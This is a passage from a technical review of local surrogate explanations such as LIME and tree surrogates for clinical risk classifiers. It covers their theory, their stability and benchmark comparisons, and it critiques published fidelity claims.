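Limits on depth and leaf size can hide effects that are present in the underlying model, as the spironolactone tree shows. One of its leaves contains patients who take oral drugs for diabetes and whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 71.9 mL/min or lower. The tree predicts that the drug harms them, but in the underlying model a clearance below 30 counts in favour of the drug, with one of the largest weights. For a diabetic patient with a clearance of 25, a reader of the tree would take the poor kidney function as a reason against the drug. Other variables in the model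 may well justify the split at 71.9, but the tree has reached its maximum depth and can't separate the patients below 30. Each leaf must also contain at least 77 of the 1,536 patients, so these patients couldn't have had their own leaf if there were fewer than 77 of them.

### The minimum split size

Researchers have paid far more attention to depth than to minimum split size. Li and colleagues search over depth and otherwise use scikit-learn's defaults, State and colleagues vary only depth, and Santana and colleagues fix both depth and leaf size. None of them tests how minimum split size affects fidelity, rule length or rule stability. Such a test would take little computation, because it could reuse the same neighbours and classifier scores for every setting.

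Without a direct test, where the minimum split size is likely to matter can be estimated with arithmetic. In a tree of depth 3 fitted to 5,000 neighbours, the nodes before the last round of questions hold 1,250 neighbours on average, so a minimum of 20 would rarely have any effect. With AraucanaXAI's 250 neighbours, those nodes hold about 62 on average, and an uneven split could easily leave one of them below 20. The setting matters most for trees fitted to a few real patients. With the 30 neighbours that Panigutti and colleagues tried in Doctor XAI, a minimum of 20 allows the first question and at most one more on any path, unless the splits are very uneven, and with 10 neighbours the tree cannot split at all.

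## What can be proved about fidelity and stability

Cross-validation measures how well a tree fits one set of synthetic patients, but not whether another set would give the same tree. Answering such questions requires mathematical theory, which is most developed for linear LIME.

### What LIME's weights converge to

With more and more synthetic patients, LIME's weights stop varying from run to run and settle on fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out these values under four assumptions:

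- The classifier is linear, so each feature has one true slope, a.
- The program draws every feature independently from a normal distribution, and all features have the same spread.
- A synthetic patient's weight falls with its ordinary distance from the real patient. (Standard LIME instead counts the features that fall in a different range.)
- The surrogate has no complexity penalty and uses all the features.

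As in standard LIME, the surrogate learns only whether each value falls in the same quarter of the distribution as the patient's. The weight for a feature then converges to

β = −a · θ / (α · (1 − α)), where θ = α · (m_all − m_in)

Here α is the share of the total weight that lies on synthetic patients in the patient's range, m_in is their weighted average value for the feature, and m_all is the average over everyone. If m_out is the average outside the range, the formula simplifies to

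β = a · (m_in − m_out)

A feature's LIME weight is the classifier's slope for that feature times the gap between the feature's average inside the patient's range and its average outside it. If the classifier ignores a feature, its slope and weight are both zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a classifier that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. With 10,000 synthetic cases, the eight weights were zero apart from sampling noise. The other two were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though their slopes have the same size. The relative size of two LIME weights is therefore a poor guide to which feature matters more.

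The gap can also be zero, and LIME's explanation then leaves out a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the risk rises by 0.01 for every extra beat per minute in heart rate. The synthetic heart rates have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, so the third quarter runs from 80 to 90.1. The patient's heart rate is 87.5.

| Kernel width (beats per minute) | Average inside the range | Average outside | LIME weight |
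|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.6 | 89.2 | −0.036 |
| 10.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 84.9 | 81.7 | +0.033 |

With a narrow kernel, most of the nearby heart rates outside the range are above 90, so being inside the range goes with a lower risk. With a wide kernel, most of them are below 80, so being inside goes with a higher risk. At a width in between, the two groups balance and heart rate disappears from the explanation. The classifier is the same in all three rows. Each weight correctly shows whether the risk is higher inside the range than outside it, but a doctor would read the first row to mean that a faster heart rate lowers the risk.

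The width at which a feature vanishes is given by

ν² = σ² · (2ξ − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μ)

if the right-hand side is positive. Here ν is the kernel width, ξ is the patient's value, q₋ and q₊ are the ends of the range, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the synthetic values. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 switched off the second feature and left the first in place. They offer no rule for choosing a good width.

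The same analysis shows that, for a linear classifier, the surrogate's prediction for the patient converges to the classifier's score for the average synthetic patient within the patient's ranges. With a kernel width of 20, this average patient has a heart rate of 84.9, compared with the real patient's 87.5, so the surrogate's risk is 0.026 too low. Adding synthetic patients makes this error more consistent but no smaller.

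Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the theory to LIME's default weights and to some non-linear classifiers, again without feature selection. With the default weights, all values outside the patient's range count equally, so the formula for a linear classifier does not depend on the kernel width. For a non-linear classifier, the width can still reduce a feature's weight to zero.

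The explanation also depends only on which ranges the patient's values fall in, so it can change completely when a value crosses a boundary. In the heart rate example, with normally distributed synthetic values, the weight is 0.065 for a patient at 90 and 0.254 for a patient at 91, although the classifier's scores for them differ by 0.01.

Classifiers with cut-offs, such as decision trees and random forests, cause the opposite problem. Suppose the risk is 0.8 when lactate is above 2.6 and 0.2 otherwise, and the third quarter of the synthetic values runs from 2.0 to 3.2, with half of them on each side of 2.6. Two patients with lactates of 2.1 and 3.1 are both in this range, so they get the same explanation. The average risk is 0.5 inside the range and 0.4 outside it, so "lactate between 2.0 and 3.2" gets a weight of +0.1 for both, although the first patient's risk is low because of their lactate.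 Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME produces misleading artefacts of this kind for tree classifiers. A tree surrogate that uses the original lactate values could put its cut-off near 2.6 and separate the two patients.

These results describe the limit, and a real run may be far from it. *GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME's weighting makes it less stable at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5 but makes little difference at widths of 1 and 5. A narrow kernel gives most synthetic cases a weight near zero, so the fit depends on the few with larger weights. *GLIME* instead draws the cases from a distribution that favours those near the original. One version converges to the same limit as LIME but needs fewer cases to be equally stable.

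### When a tree can match the classifier exactly

Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree*, first presented in 2020, comes with a guarantee of perfect fidelity. Like the original LIME, it works with components that are present or absent, such as the segments of an image. A tree that splits on all d components has d levels and 2ᵈ leaves, one for each combination of components, so each leaf can store the classifier's exact output for its combination.

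The guarantee holds only if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and each combination corresponds to exactly one input. Diagnosis codes can meet the second condition if a program removes only whole groups of codes, as Doctor XAI does. The example patient, with groups 276, 507 and 530, then has eight possible records, and a tree with three levels can reproduce the classifier's answers to all of them.

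This works more like a lookup table than a simplification, and the table grows quickly. Eight components need 256 leaves and forty need about 1.1 trillion. With forty components, the explanation for one patient would be a rule with up to forty conditions.

The published version of *LIMEtree* (2025) also proves a guarantee for shallower trees. For each leaf, the program finds the combination with the fewest components removed and replaces the leaf's prediction with the classifier's score for that combination. Suppose a tree splits only on groups 276 and 530, and both are absent in one leaf. Two records reach this leaf, one with group 507 and one without. The leaf gets the classifier's score for the record with 507, so its prediction is exact for that record but may be wrong for the other. Counterfactuals read from such a tree are exact as long as they refer to these minimal changes.

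Neither guarantee holds for numeric tabular data, which most clinical classifiers use. A leaf makes a single prediction for all the lactate values in the patient's range, but the classifier may score each of those thousands of values differently. Sokol and Flach measured the resulting error in experiments. The figures below are the average weighted squared errors for the classifier's three most likely classes.

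| Data | LIME | Tree at 66% of full depth | Tree with overwritten leaves | Tree without a depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine (table) | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest Covertypes (table) | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

The trees with overwritten leaves had 75% of full depth for images and full depth for tabular data. They did well on images, but on the Wine data their error was 18 times LIME's, because each leaf took its prediction from a single point although many different wines reached it. A hospital with tabular data should therefore not overwrite the leaves.

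The ordinary trees beat LIME on all five datasets, but they were deep. Full depth means one level per feature, so 66% of full depth is eight or nine questions for the 13 features of the Wine data and about 36 for the 54 features of Forest Covertypes. The comparison shows that a deep tree can imitate a classifier better than a linear model that uses every feature, but it provides little evidence about trees with three questions.

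Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each person saw an image containing three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, with either six LIME explanations or a single tree covering the same six predictions. They then answered questions such as how the presence of the cat affected the classifier's confidence that there was a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree. Yet all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and reading the tree manually difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach suspect that people misread the LIME explanations and were overconfident. Eight people are too few to settle this, and none of them was judging a patient's risk, but the result is a reason not to choose an explanation method by asking users which one feels easier.

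### Why the same split should win again

For stability, Li and colleagues argue that small changes in the sample don't affect a tree as long as its best split is clearly better than the others. Let G be the error left after a split, as in the earlier criterion, so lower is better. The margin is

γ = G(runner-up) − G(best)

If a new set of synthetic patients changes the difference between the two errors by less than γ, the best split stays the best. The same argument applies at each lower level of the tree. Each leaf's prediction is an average, which also changes little.

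For the eight patients in the earlier example, the best split is on lactate at 2.25, with G = 0.0125. The next best is on lactate at 2.75, with G = 0.021, and the best split on blood pressure has G = 0.051. The margin is therefore 0.0085 for the cut-off and 0.0385 for choosing lactate over blood pressure.

The argument is valid, but it needs a larger margin than it first appears to. Li and colleagues compare the margin with the change in G. But if the best split's error can rise by some amount while the runner-up's falls by the same amount, the margin has to be twice that amount. With 5,000 synthetic patients, neighbouring lactate cut-offs differ by a single patient, so the margin between them is practically zero and the exact cut-off will change from run to run. At best, the tree keeps the same features and roughly the same cut-offs.

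The margin must also be large enough at every level, and each split at a lower level is based on fewer patients. If the splits are even, the third question on any path through a tree fitted to 5,000 patients is based on 1,250 of them, so its sampling noise is twice that of the first. Suppose each split has a 95% chance of coming out the same in a new run, independently of the others. A three-level tree has seven splits, so the whole tree repeats in 70% of runs. One patient's rule depends on only three of those splits, so it repeats in 86%.

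Correlated laboratory values are the hardest case. Take 100 patients, half of them over 70 in every group:

| Creatinine | Urea | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 45 |
| High | Normal | 5 |
| Normal | High | 5 |
| Normal | Normal | 45 |

The classifier starts at a risk of 0.10 and adds 0.31 for high creatinine, 0.30 for high urea and 0.20 for age over 70. A first split on creatinine reduces the average squared error by 0.0756, one on urea by 0.0751 and one on age by 0.0100. Creatinine and urea differ by only 0.00055, so chance can easily decide which of them the tree splits on first. In either case, age is the better second split, because the other blood test adds little once the first is known. A tree with two levels therefore contains age and only one of the two blood tests.

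A 75-year-old with a stomach bleed has high urea and normal creatinine, and the classifier predicts a risk of 0.60. The first tree gives the explanation "creatinine normal, over 70", with a risk of 0.33. The second gives "urea high, over 70", with a risk of 0.88. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the first tree explains why there is no alarm, even though the classifier's prediction would trigger one, as would the second tree's. Both trees have an R² of 0.91 over the whole neighbourhood, so overall fidelity can't be used to choose between them.

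Li and colleagues contrast trees with linear surrogates, whose weights can fluctuate widely when features are correlated. But correlation also shrinks a tree's margin. LIME even has an advantage when two features are exact duplicates, because its ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, divides the weight equally between them, while a tree picks one. The measured results are mixed, with Tilia more stable than LIME in 11 of 20 comparisons.

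### Drawing patients until the winner is clear

A classifier can score any number of synthetic patients, so the program fitting a surrogate can keep drawing them until the best candidate beats the next best by a statistically significant margin. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) applies this to linear LIME. It adds features one at a time, and at each step it compares the two that correlate most strongly with the surrogate's residuals. If the difference between their correlations isn't statistically significant, it draws more synthetic patients and starts again.

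The required number follows from a standard formula. For each synthetic patient, calculate how much more the best candidate gains than the runner-up. If these differences have mean D and standard deviation s, a one-sided 5% test needs about

n = (1.645 · s / D)²

patients. For D = 0.01 and s = 0.2, this is (1.645 × 0.2 / 0.01)² = 32.9², or about 1,082. For D = 0.001 it is about 108,000, because a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many patients.

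This shows that one candidate is really better than the other, but *S-LIME* tests whether a second, independent set of synthetic patients would give the same winner. Both sets vary at random, so the variance doubles and so do the required sample sizes, to about 2,160 and 216,000. At one millisecond per query, the larger sample takes more than three and a half minutes for a single comparison.

In the creatinine and urea example, D is 0.00055 and s is about 0.035, so the first formula gives about 11,000 patients and the second about 22,000. With LIME's default of 5,000, urea would score higher than creatinine in about one run in eight.

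The program can't know D and s in advance, so it estimates them as it goes. If a test with n patients gives a p-value of p, the next attempt uses

n′ = n · (z₀.₀₅ / zₚ)²

where z₀.₀₅ is 1.645 and zₚ is the corresponding value for p. For example, if 1,000 patients give p = 0.20, then zₚ is 0.842 and the program increases the number to about 3,820. If two features matter exactly equally, no number is enough, so *S-LIME* stops at a fixed maximum and accepts whichever is ahead.

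Zhou, Hooker and Wang tested S-LIME on a forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. In 100 runs of ordinary LIME on one patient, each with 1,000 synthetic patients, only three features appeared in the top five every time. They also ran both methods 20 times on the same patient. For the top five features, the mean Jaccard distance between runs was 0.41 with LIME and 0.15 with S-LIME, which used up to 10,000 synthetic patients. For the top four, it was 0.34 with LIME and 0 with S-LIME. S-LIME's remaining disagreement over the top five came from two features with almost the same effect.

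The difference was larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of intensive care data. The network has 25 variables for each hour, so LIME has to choose among 600 features. For two patients, the mean distances between top-five lists were:

| Patient | LIME, 1,000 synthetic patients | *S-LIME*, up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 0 |
| Second | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A distance of 0.74 means that two explanations of the same prediction typically share about two features out of five, so a doctor who ran LIME twice would get two mostly different lists of reasons. This result comes from only two patients. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit this kind of network at all, and making the lists stable would not remove that doubt.

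The method for trees is older. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, fitted global surrogates, but their test works at any node:

1. Draw synthetic patients that belong in the node and get the classifier's scores for them.
2. Compare the best split with each rival, considering only cut-offs halfway between values in the original data.
3. Add up the p-values. The sum is an upper bound on the chance that a new sample would choose another split.
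4. If the sum is too high, draw more patients, up to a maximum. Otherwise make the split and repeat the procedure in both halves.

Limiting the cut-offs deals with near-ties between neighbouring cut-offs. Drawing new patients at each node keeps the lower questions from depending on what is left of the first sample.

Getting the same tree every time required a very large number of synthetic cases. In a simulation with five features, the researchers built 100 trees from the same forest. All 100 had the same structure only when the program could draw up to a million synthetic cases per split. They also fitted a tree to imitate a forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-item questionnaire, using data on 836 people. The tree asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 synthetic people per split, only 86 of 100 runs gave the same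 tree, because with 88 questions to choose from, many splits are nearly equally good.

Sampling more patients makes the tree more reproducible but no more faithful to the classifier. In the journal version, *Approximation trees* (2024), agreement with the classifier stayed the same whatever the maximum sample size. This is expected, because the program needs a huge sample only when two splits are almost equally good, and then either gives about the same fidelity. The choice still matters to the reader, who sees either "creatinine" or "urea" in the tree. When the test reaches the maximum sample size without separating the two splits, showing both features would be more honest than picking one.

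The journal version also lets the user choose the synthetic patients and centre them on one patient, as LIME does. A local surrogate would then take less computation to stabilise than these examples suggest, because only the splits on that patient's path need the test. But the counterfactuals come from other branches, whose splits would need it too.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add a second test, for when to stop growing the tree. A random forest trained on different patients would give somewhat different scores, and statisticians can estimate by how much. If the forest's scores within a node vary no more than this, further splits probably describe accidents of its training data. The researchers tried the test on 500 simulated datasets for which the correct tree had one question. It allowed that question in 497 of them and never allowed a second. In the depression example, the tree reached its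 depth limit before it met the test's condition for stopping, so five questions were too few to capture all the real structure. Accidents of the training data still help explain a score that a hospital's classifier has already given, because they affected it. The test is therefore less useful to a doctor asking about that score than to someone who wants to know whether the reasons would survive retraining.

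### What the proofs leave out

All these results take the neighbourhood as given. The theory of LIME's weights describes their limit for whatever distribution the program samples from, and the significance tests check whether another sample from that distribution would give the same split. Neither shows whether the distribution suits the patient or includes impossible patients.

With 100,000 synthetic patients drawn in the proportions of the creatinine and urea example, the first split is on creatinine in practically every run. The 75-year-old with the bleed then gets the explanation "creatinine normal, over 70", with a risk of 0.33. This explanation passes the stability test, but the classifier's risk is 0.60, and the explanation omits high urea, which added 0.30 to that risk. If the four combinations of creatinine and urea were equally common in the neighbourhood, the tree would split on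 both blood tests and predict 0.50.

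## Experiments on public benchmark data

The proofs cover simplified classifiers or take the neighbourhood as given, so researchers mostly test their surrogates by experiment. The usual experiment uses public data:

1. Train a classifier on most of a dataset, often 80% of it.
2. Explain its predictions for some of the remaining cases with several methods.
3. Score the explanations, usually for fidelity and stability, and compare the averages.

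Researchers can compute both scores just by querying the classifier, without knowing why it made its predictions. A test of faithfulness is harder to set up because it requires that knowledge.

### Classifiers with known reasons

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that people can read, so that they could check its explanations against the words each classifier used. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each either positive or negative. For each set, they trained a decision tree and a logistic regression on 1,600 reviews, limiting both to ten words per prediction. They then explained the predictions for the other 400 reviews, using 15,000 perturbed copies of each, and counted how many of the classifier's words appeared in the explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average for both classifiers and both sets.

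A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision tree. Deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. A hospital classifier could behave the same way. If high lactate and low blood pressure are each enough to trigger an alarm, correcting only one of them doesn't stop the alarm.

The test is lenient, though, because LIME listed ten words per review and wrong ones did not lower the score. If the classifier used four words, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The score also did not depend on the signs or sizes of the weights, so a linear surrogate could score well without showing how the tree combined its words.

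In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether each prediction would change without them. A simulated user had to guess whether it would, using only the surrogate. LIME's F1 scores were between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100 for four kinds of classifier, including a forest of 1,000 trees, while the deletion method scored between 45.0 and 58.1. These results may not apply to hospital records, because a word can be removed from a review but a patient always has a blood pressure.

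### Tilia's results

Tilia offers the most direct comparison of tree and linear surrogates because it changes little else in LIME. Li and colleagues used eight datasets with 150 to 5,404 cases and 4 to 168 features. Only one is medical, covering 768 people with or without diabetes. For each dataset, they trained ten random forests and kept the most accurate. They then explained its predictions for up to 30 test cases, using five random seeds.

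They also used tree surrogates in four variants of LIME. S-LIME draws synthetic cases until its choice of features is stable. BayLIME uses a Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge. CALIME generates synthetic cases from a model of the causal relations between features, and DLIME uses clusters of real cases. The table shows R² for LIME and two of the variants, averaged over the classes for iris and glass.

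| Dataset | Features | LIME, linear | LIME, tree | S-LIME, linear | S-LIME, tree | CALIME, linear | CALIME, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| phoneme | 5 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| diabetes | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| glass | 9 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
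| fri_c4 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| tecator | 124 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| clean1 | 168 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both LIME and S-LIME, the tree had the higher R² for every class, 42 comparisons in all. The average gain was 0.32 for LIME and 0.35 for S-LIME. The gains were smaller on the diabetes data, where R² rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for LIME and from 0.72 to 0.89 for S-LIME.

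The tree rarely helped with the other variants. It won 12 of 21 comparisons for BayLIME, by small margins, and 3 of 42 for CALIME and DLIME together, bringing its total to 57 of 105. Some of these comparisons are duplicates, because in a dataset with two classes the probability of one class is one minus that of the other, so R² is the same for both. Counting each of these pairs once leaves 41 wins out of 75, which is about the same share but less evidence.

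The BayLIME results are hard to explain. On the first iris class, Tilia had an R² of 1.00 with LIME but 0.52 with BayLIME, the same as BayLIME's linear surrogate. BayLIME samples in the same way as LIME, so a tree fitted to its samples should do about as well. Li and colleagues suggest that BayLIME's priors limit the benefit of a tree, but the tree is supposed to replace the regression that contains those priors. The reported R² may still be that of the regression.

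With CALIME, the linear surrogate matched or beat the tree on every dataset in the table. Li and colleagues think that careful sampling leaves less complexity for a tree to capture. This could explain a tie, but not a drop from 0.94 to 0.76 on the diabetes data. Perhaps when features vary together, as they do in real patients, the forest's predicted risk rises fairly steadily with them, and a straight line fits this better than a tree's few steps.

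In their abstract, Li and colleagues write that Tilia outperforms LIME and recent variants on fidelity and stability, with up to 100% fidelity and perfectly consistent explanations. Tilia reached 100% fidelity on iris and clean1, but the linear CALIME surrogate also scored 1.00 on clean1. Tilia's explanations were perfectly consistent only on datasets with eight features or fewer. Linear CALIME had higher fidelity than every tree on the diabetes data (0.94 against 0.89 for the best tree) and on fri_c4 (0.89 against 0.84). These two datasets make up four of the 21 classes, yet Li and colleagues report that Tilia had the highest fidelity in all 21.

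Switching to a tree changed stability little on average. The mean Jaccard distance between runs, which is lower when explanations are more stable, fell by 0.02 for LIME but rose by 0.03 for S-LIME, a method designed for stability. In each case, the tree was more stable in 11 of 20 classes. (One class in the glass data had no test cases.) On the ionosphere data, switching LIME to a tree raised the distance from 0.28 to 0.41. The tree did better on the three datasets with at least 100 features, for example lowering the distance from 0.58 to 0.48 on clean1. These figures come from the binned scores, which already favour the tree.

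### A neural network instead of a forest

A random forest's output changes in steps, like a surrogate tree's, so a tree can approximate it easily. A neural network's output usually changes more smoothly, so *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* provides a harder test by using a network with four hidden layers as its classifier.

The paper also proposes a new surrogate. A program fits an ordinary tree to the perturbed copies and rewrites it as a small neural network, with one unit for each question and one for each leaf. It then softens the questions. An ordinary question returns +1 on one side of the cut-off and −1 on the other, while the soft version returns

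tanh(γ · (value − cut-off))

where γ sets how sharp the change is. The experiments use γ = 1. With a cut-off of 2.25, a lactate of 2.2 would then give −0.05 and a lactate of 2.3 would give +0.05, instead of −1 and +1. Finally, the program adjusts the cut-offs and leaf values by gradient descent until the surrogate matches the classifier's scores as closely as possible.

Softening the splits removes the sudden jumps that make ordinary trees misleading near a cut-off, but a prediction no longer comes from a single rule. Every leaf contributes to the score, so the path a patient follows through the tree explains only part of it.

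The table gives R² on eight public datasets. The last column is GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but samples closer to the case.

| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural tree | GLIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
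| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The ordinary tree beat the linear surrogate on six datasets, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on imitating forests. But on iris it reached only 0.777, whereas Tilia's trees reached 0.99 or more when they imitated a forest. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap.

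The tree scored far below the linear surrogate on diabetes progression and Ames house prices. This diabetes dataset gives a numerical measure of disease progression for 442 people, so the result doesn't contradict Tilia's on the other diabetes dataset. The linear surrogate's high scores suggest that the network's predictions were nearly linear on both datasets, and a tree needs many steps to approximate a straight line.

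GLIME beat the ordinary tree on six datasets and the neural tree on two. Like the CALIME results, these results suggest that a linear surrogate with good sampling can do better than a tree with LIME's sampling.

The neural tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on all eight datasets. On the digits dataset, the similarity between runs was 0.816 for the neural tree and 0.980 for the linear surrogate. The ordinary tree's similarity was within 0.02 of the linear surrogate's on every dataset. The researchers argue that more variation between runs increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This is little help to a doctor who sees one explanation and can't tell whether it came from a good run.

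The same study also compared each case's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. The ordinary tree gave neighbouring cases more similar explanations than the linear surrogate did on five datasets, including breast cancer (0.873 against 0.812), even though two similar patients can fall on opposite sides of a tree's cut-off. On diabetes progression the linear surrogate did much better (0.956 against 0.794).

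The two studies have conflicting results for DLIME, which does not sample at random and so should give the same explanation every time. In the neural tree study, its similarity between runs is 1.000 on every dataset, but Li and colleagues report Jaccard distances of 0.51 to 0.69. One evaluation must therefore have included a source of variation that the other left out.

### Other comparisons

Several other studies found that trees fit better than LIME's linear surrogate. Thombre (2024), in *Comparison of decision trees with Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) technique*, compared the two as surrogates for support vector regression, which often produces smooth curves, on five datasets. The trees had a lower error than LIME in 87% of runs. An ordinary linear regression also had a lower error than LIME in 73% of runs. This second difference was not statistically significant,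 but it suggests that some of LIME's error may come from its sampling and weighting.

In *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020), both LORE's trees and a hybrid surrogate had higher fidelity than LIME on classification tasks. The hybrid is a tree with a small linear model in each leaf, so its predictions can vary linearly within a leaf. Unlike LORE's classification trees, it also works for numerical predictions.

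Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene report the highest scores in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*. They explained classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks, using 5,000 perturbed copies and 30 runs per setting. Tree surrogates reached an R² of about 1.000 for all four classifiers under three of the five sampling distributions. The linear surrogate's R² fell as low as 0.047.

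Three of the four classifiers were built from trees, and the output of the fourth, which uses the labels of the three nearest training cases, also changes in steps. The researchers explained predictions for only three cases. Any fully grown tree scores an R² of 1.000 on the data used to fit it, whatever the classifier, so this result shows little about faithfulness without the tree's depth and a test on new samples.

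Despite this near-perfect fidelity, the trees were not always stable. With normally distributed samples, the average overlap between the top ten features of two runs was 0.71 for the decision-tree classifier. With samples from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of large values, the overlap reached 0.99 for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Better samples or a better surrogate

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tried to separate the effect of sampling from that of the surrogate. They compared three methods:

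- LIME, which samples widely and gives distant copies less weight.
- LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate but draws its samples from a ball around the case.
- Their own method, HF-LIME, which samples like LEMON but fits splines, functions made of straight pieces that can change slope at a cut-off.

The experiments measured the surrogates' error on 50,000 new samples near each case, for five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's and the splines' was 65% lower, so most of the improvement came from better samples. LEMON may have had some advantage because it fits its surrogate to the same kind of samples the test uses, but a local explanation should be accurate near the case.

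The splines' extra gain depended on the classifier. These are the root mean squared errors at LIME's default kernel width for the three medical datasets:

| Dataset | Classifier | LIME | LEMON | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
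| Liver disease | Random forest | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Liver disease | Neural network | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

Over all five datasets at this width, replacing LEMON's linear surrogate with splines cut the error by an average of 38% for the forests but only 4% for the neural networks. On breast cancer, the splines imitated the network less accurately than the linear surrogate did. Splines, like trees, rely on cut-offs, so a tree's advantage over a well-sampled linear surrogate would probably also be smaller for a neural network than for a forest. Shrestha and colleagues did not test trees, which they consider too inaccurate for this purpose. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates*, another study of surrogates made of straight pieces, also reports higher fidelity and stability than LIME.

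None of these studies fits a tree limited to three questions to samples drawn by LEMON's or GLIME's method. A hospital would need to see such trees compared with linear surrogates, because trees fitted in LIME's neighbourhood beat linear surrogates mostly where the linear surrogates have poor samples.

### Errors near the patient

Most of these experiments average the error over the whole neighbourhood, so a surrogate can score well and still be wrong about the patient. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 points where its prediction was close to 50%. He fitted a logistic regression around each point and tested it on new samples. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within 0.3 of the point. A score that, like R², compares the error with that of a constant prediction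 was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 close to the point.

The overall error barely reflects the error near the case because few samples fall there. Burger drew the samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 4.4% lie within 0.3 of the case. These samples contribute about 0.005 to the overall error of 0.0536, so even a perfect surrogate there would only lower it to about 0.049. With forty features instead of two, practically no samples would lie that close.

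Burger chose points on the decision boundary, where a classifier is hardest to approximate, so the gap would probably be smaller for a typical patient. But explanations matter most for patients near an alarm threshold. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) similarly points out that LIME's surrogate can be accurate on average but unreliable among cases that share the patient's values for the features the explanation names.

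Many of the samples in such tests are impossible. In a second experiment, Burger added normally distributed noise to five features of people in a census dataset. About 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, whether or not the sampling preserved the correlations between features (73.2% with them, 72.9% without). Most people in the data have no capital gains or losses, so the noise makes each of these values negative about half the time. Hospital records also contain many values that are usually zero, such as the number of earlier admissions or units of blood transfused. A fidelity score on such samples mostly measures how well the surrogate copies the classifier's answers for impossible patients.

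The choice of samples can also favour one method over another. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, note that measuring fidelity on LIME's neighbourhood favours LIME, because LIME minimises its error on those samples. On one case from a dataset about drug use, LIME's fidelity was 0.762 and SHAP's was 0.375. In a test much like checking a tree's counterfactuals, they then used each explanation to move the case to the point where the classifier's decision should change, and queried the classifier there. SHAP's point was closer to the real boundary, despite its lower fidelity.

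SHAP's credits are guaranteed to add up to the classifier's output only if the explanation includes every feature. In the same example, the credits for just the four most important features added up to 0.67, while the classifier's prediction was 0.72.

### Judging local explanations by global importance

Li and colleagues also tested Tilia's faithfulness on the book reviews from the 2016 experiment, again with a logistic regression and a decision tree as classifiers. They counted the classifier's ten most important words overall as correct. An explanation scored a point for each of these words that it named, if the word occurred in the review.

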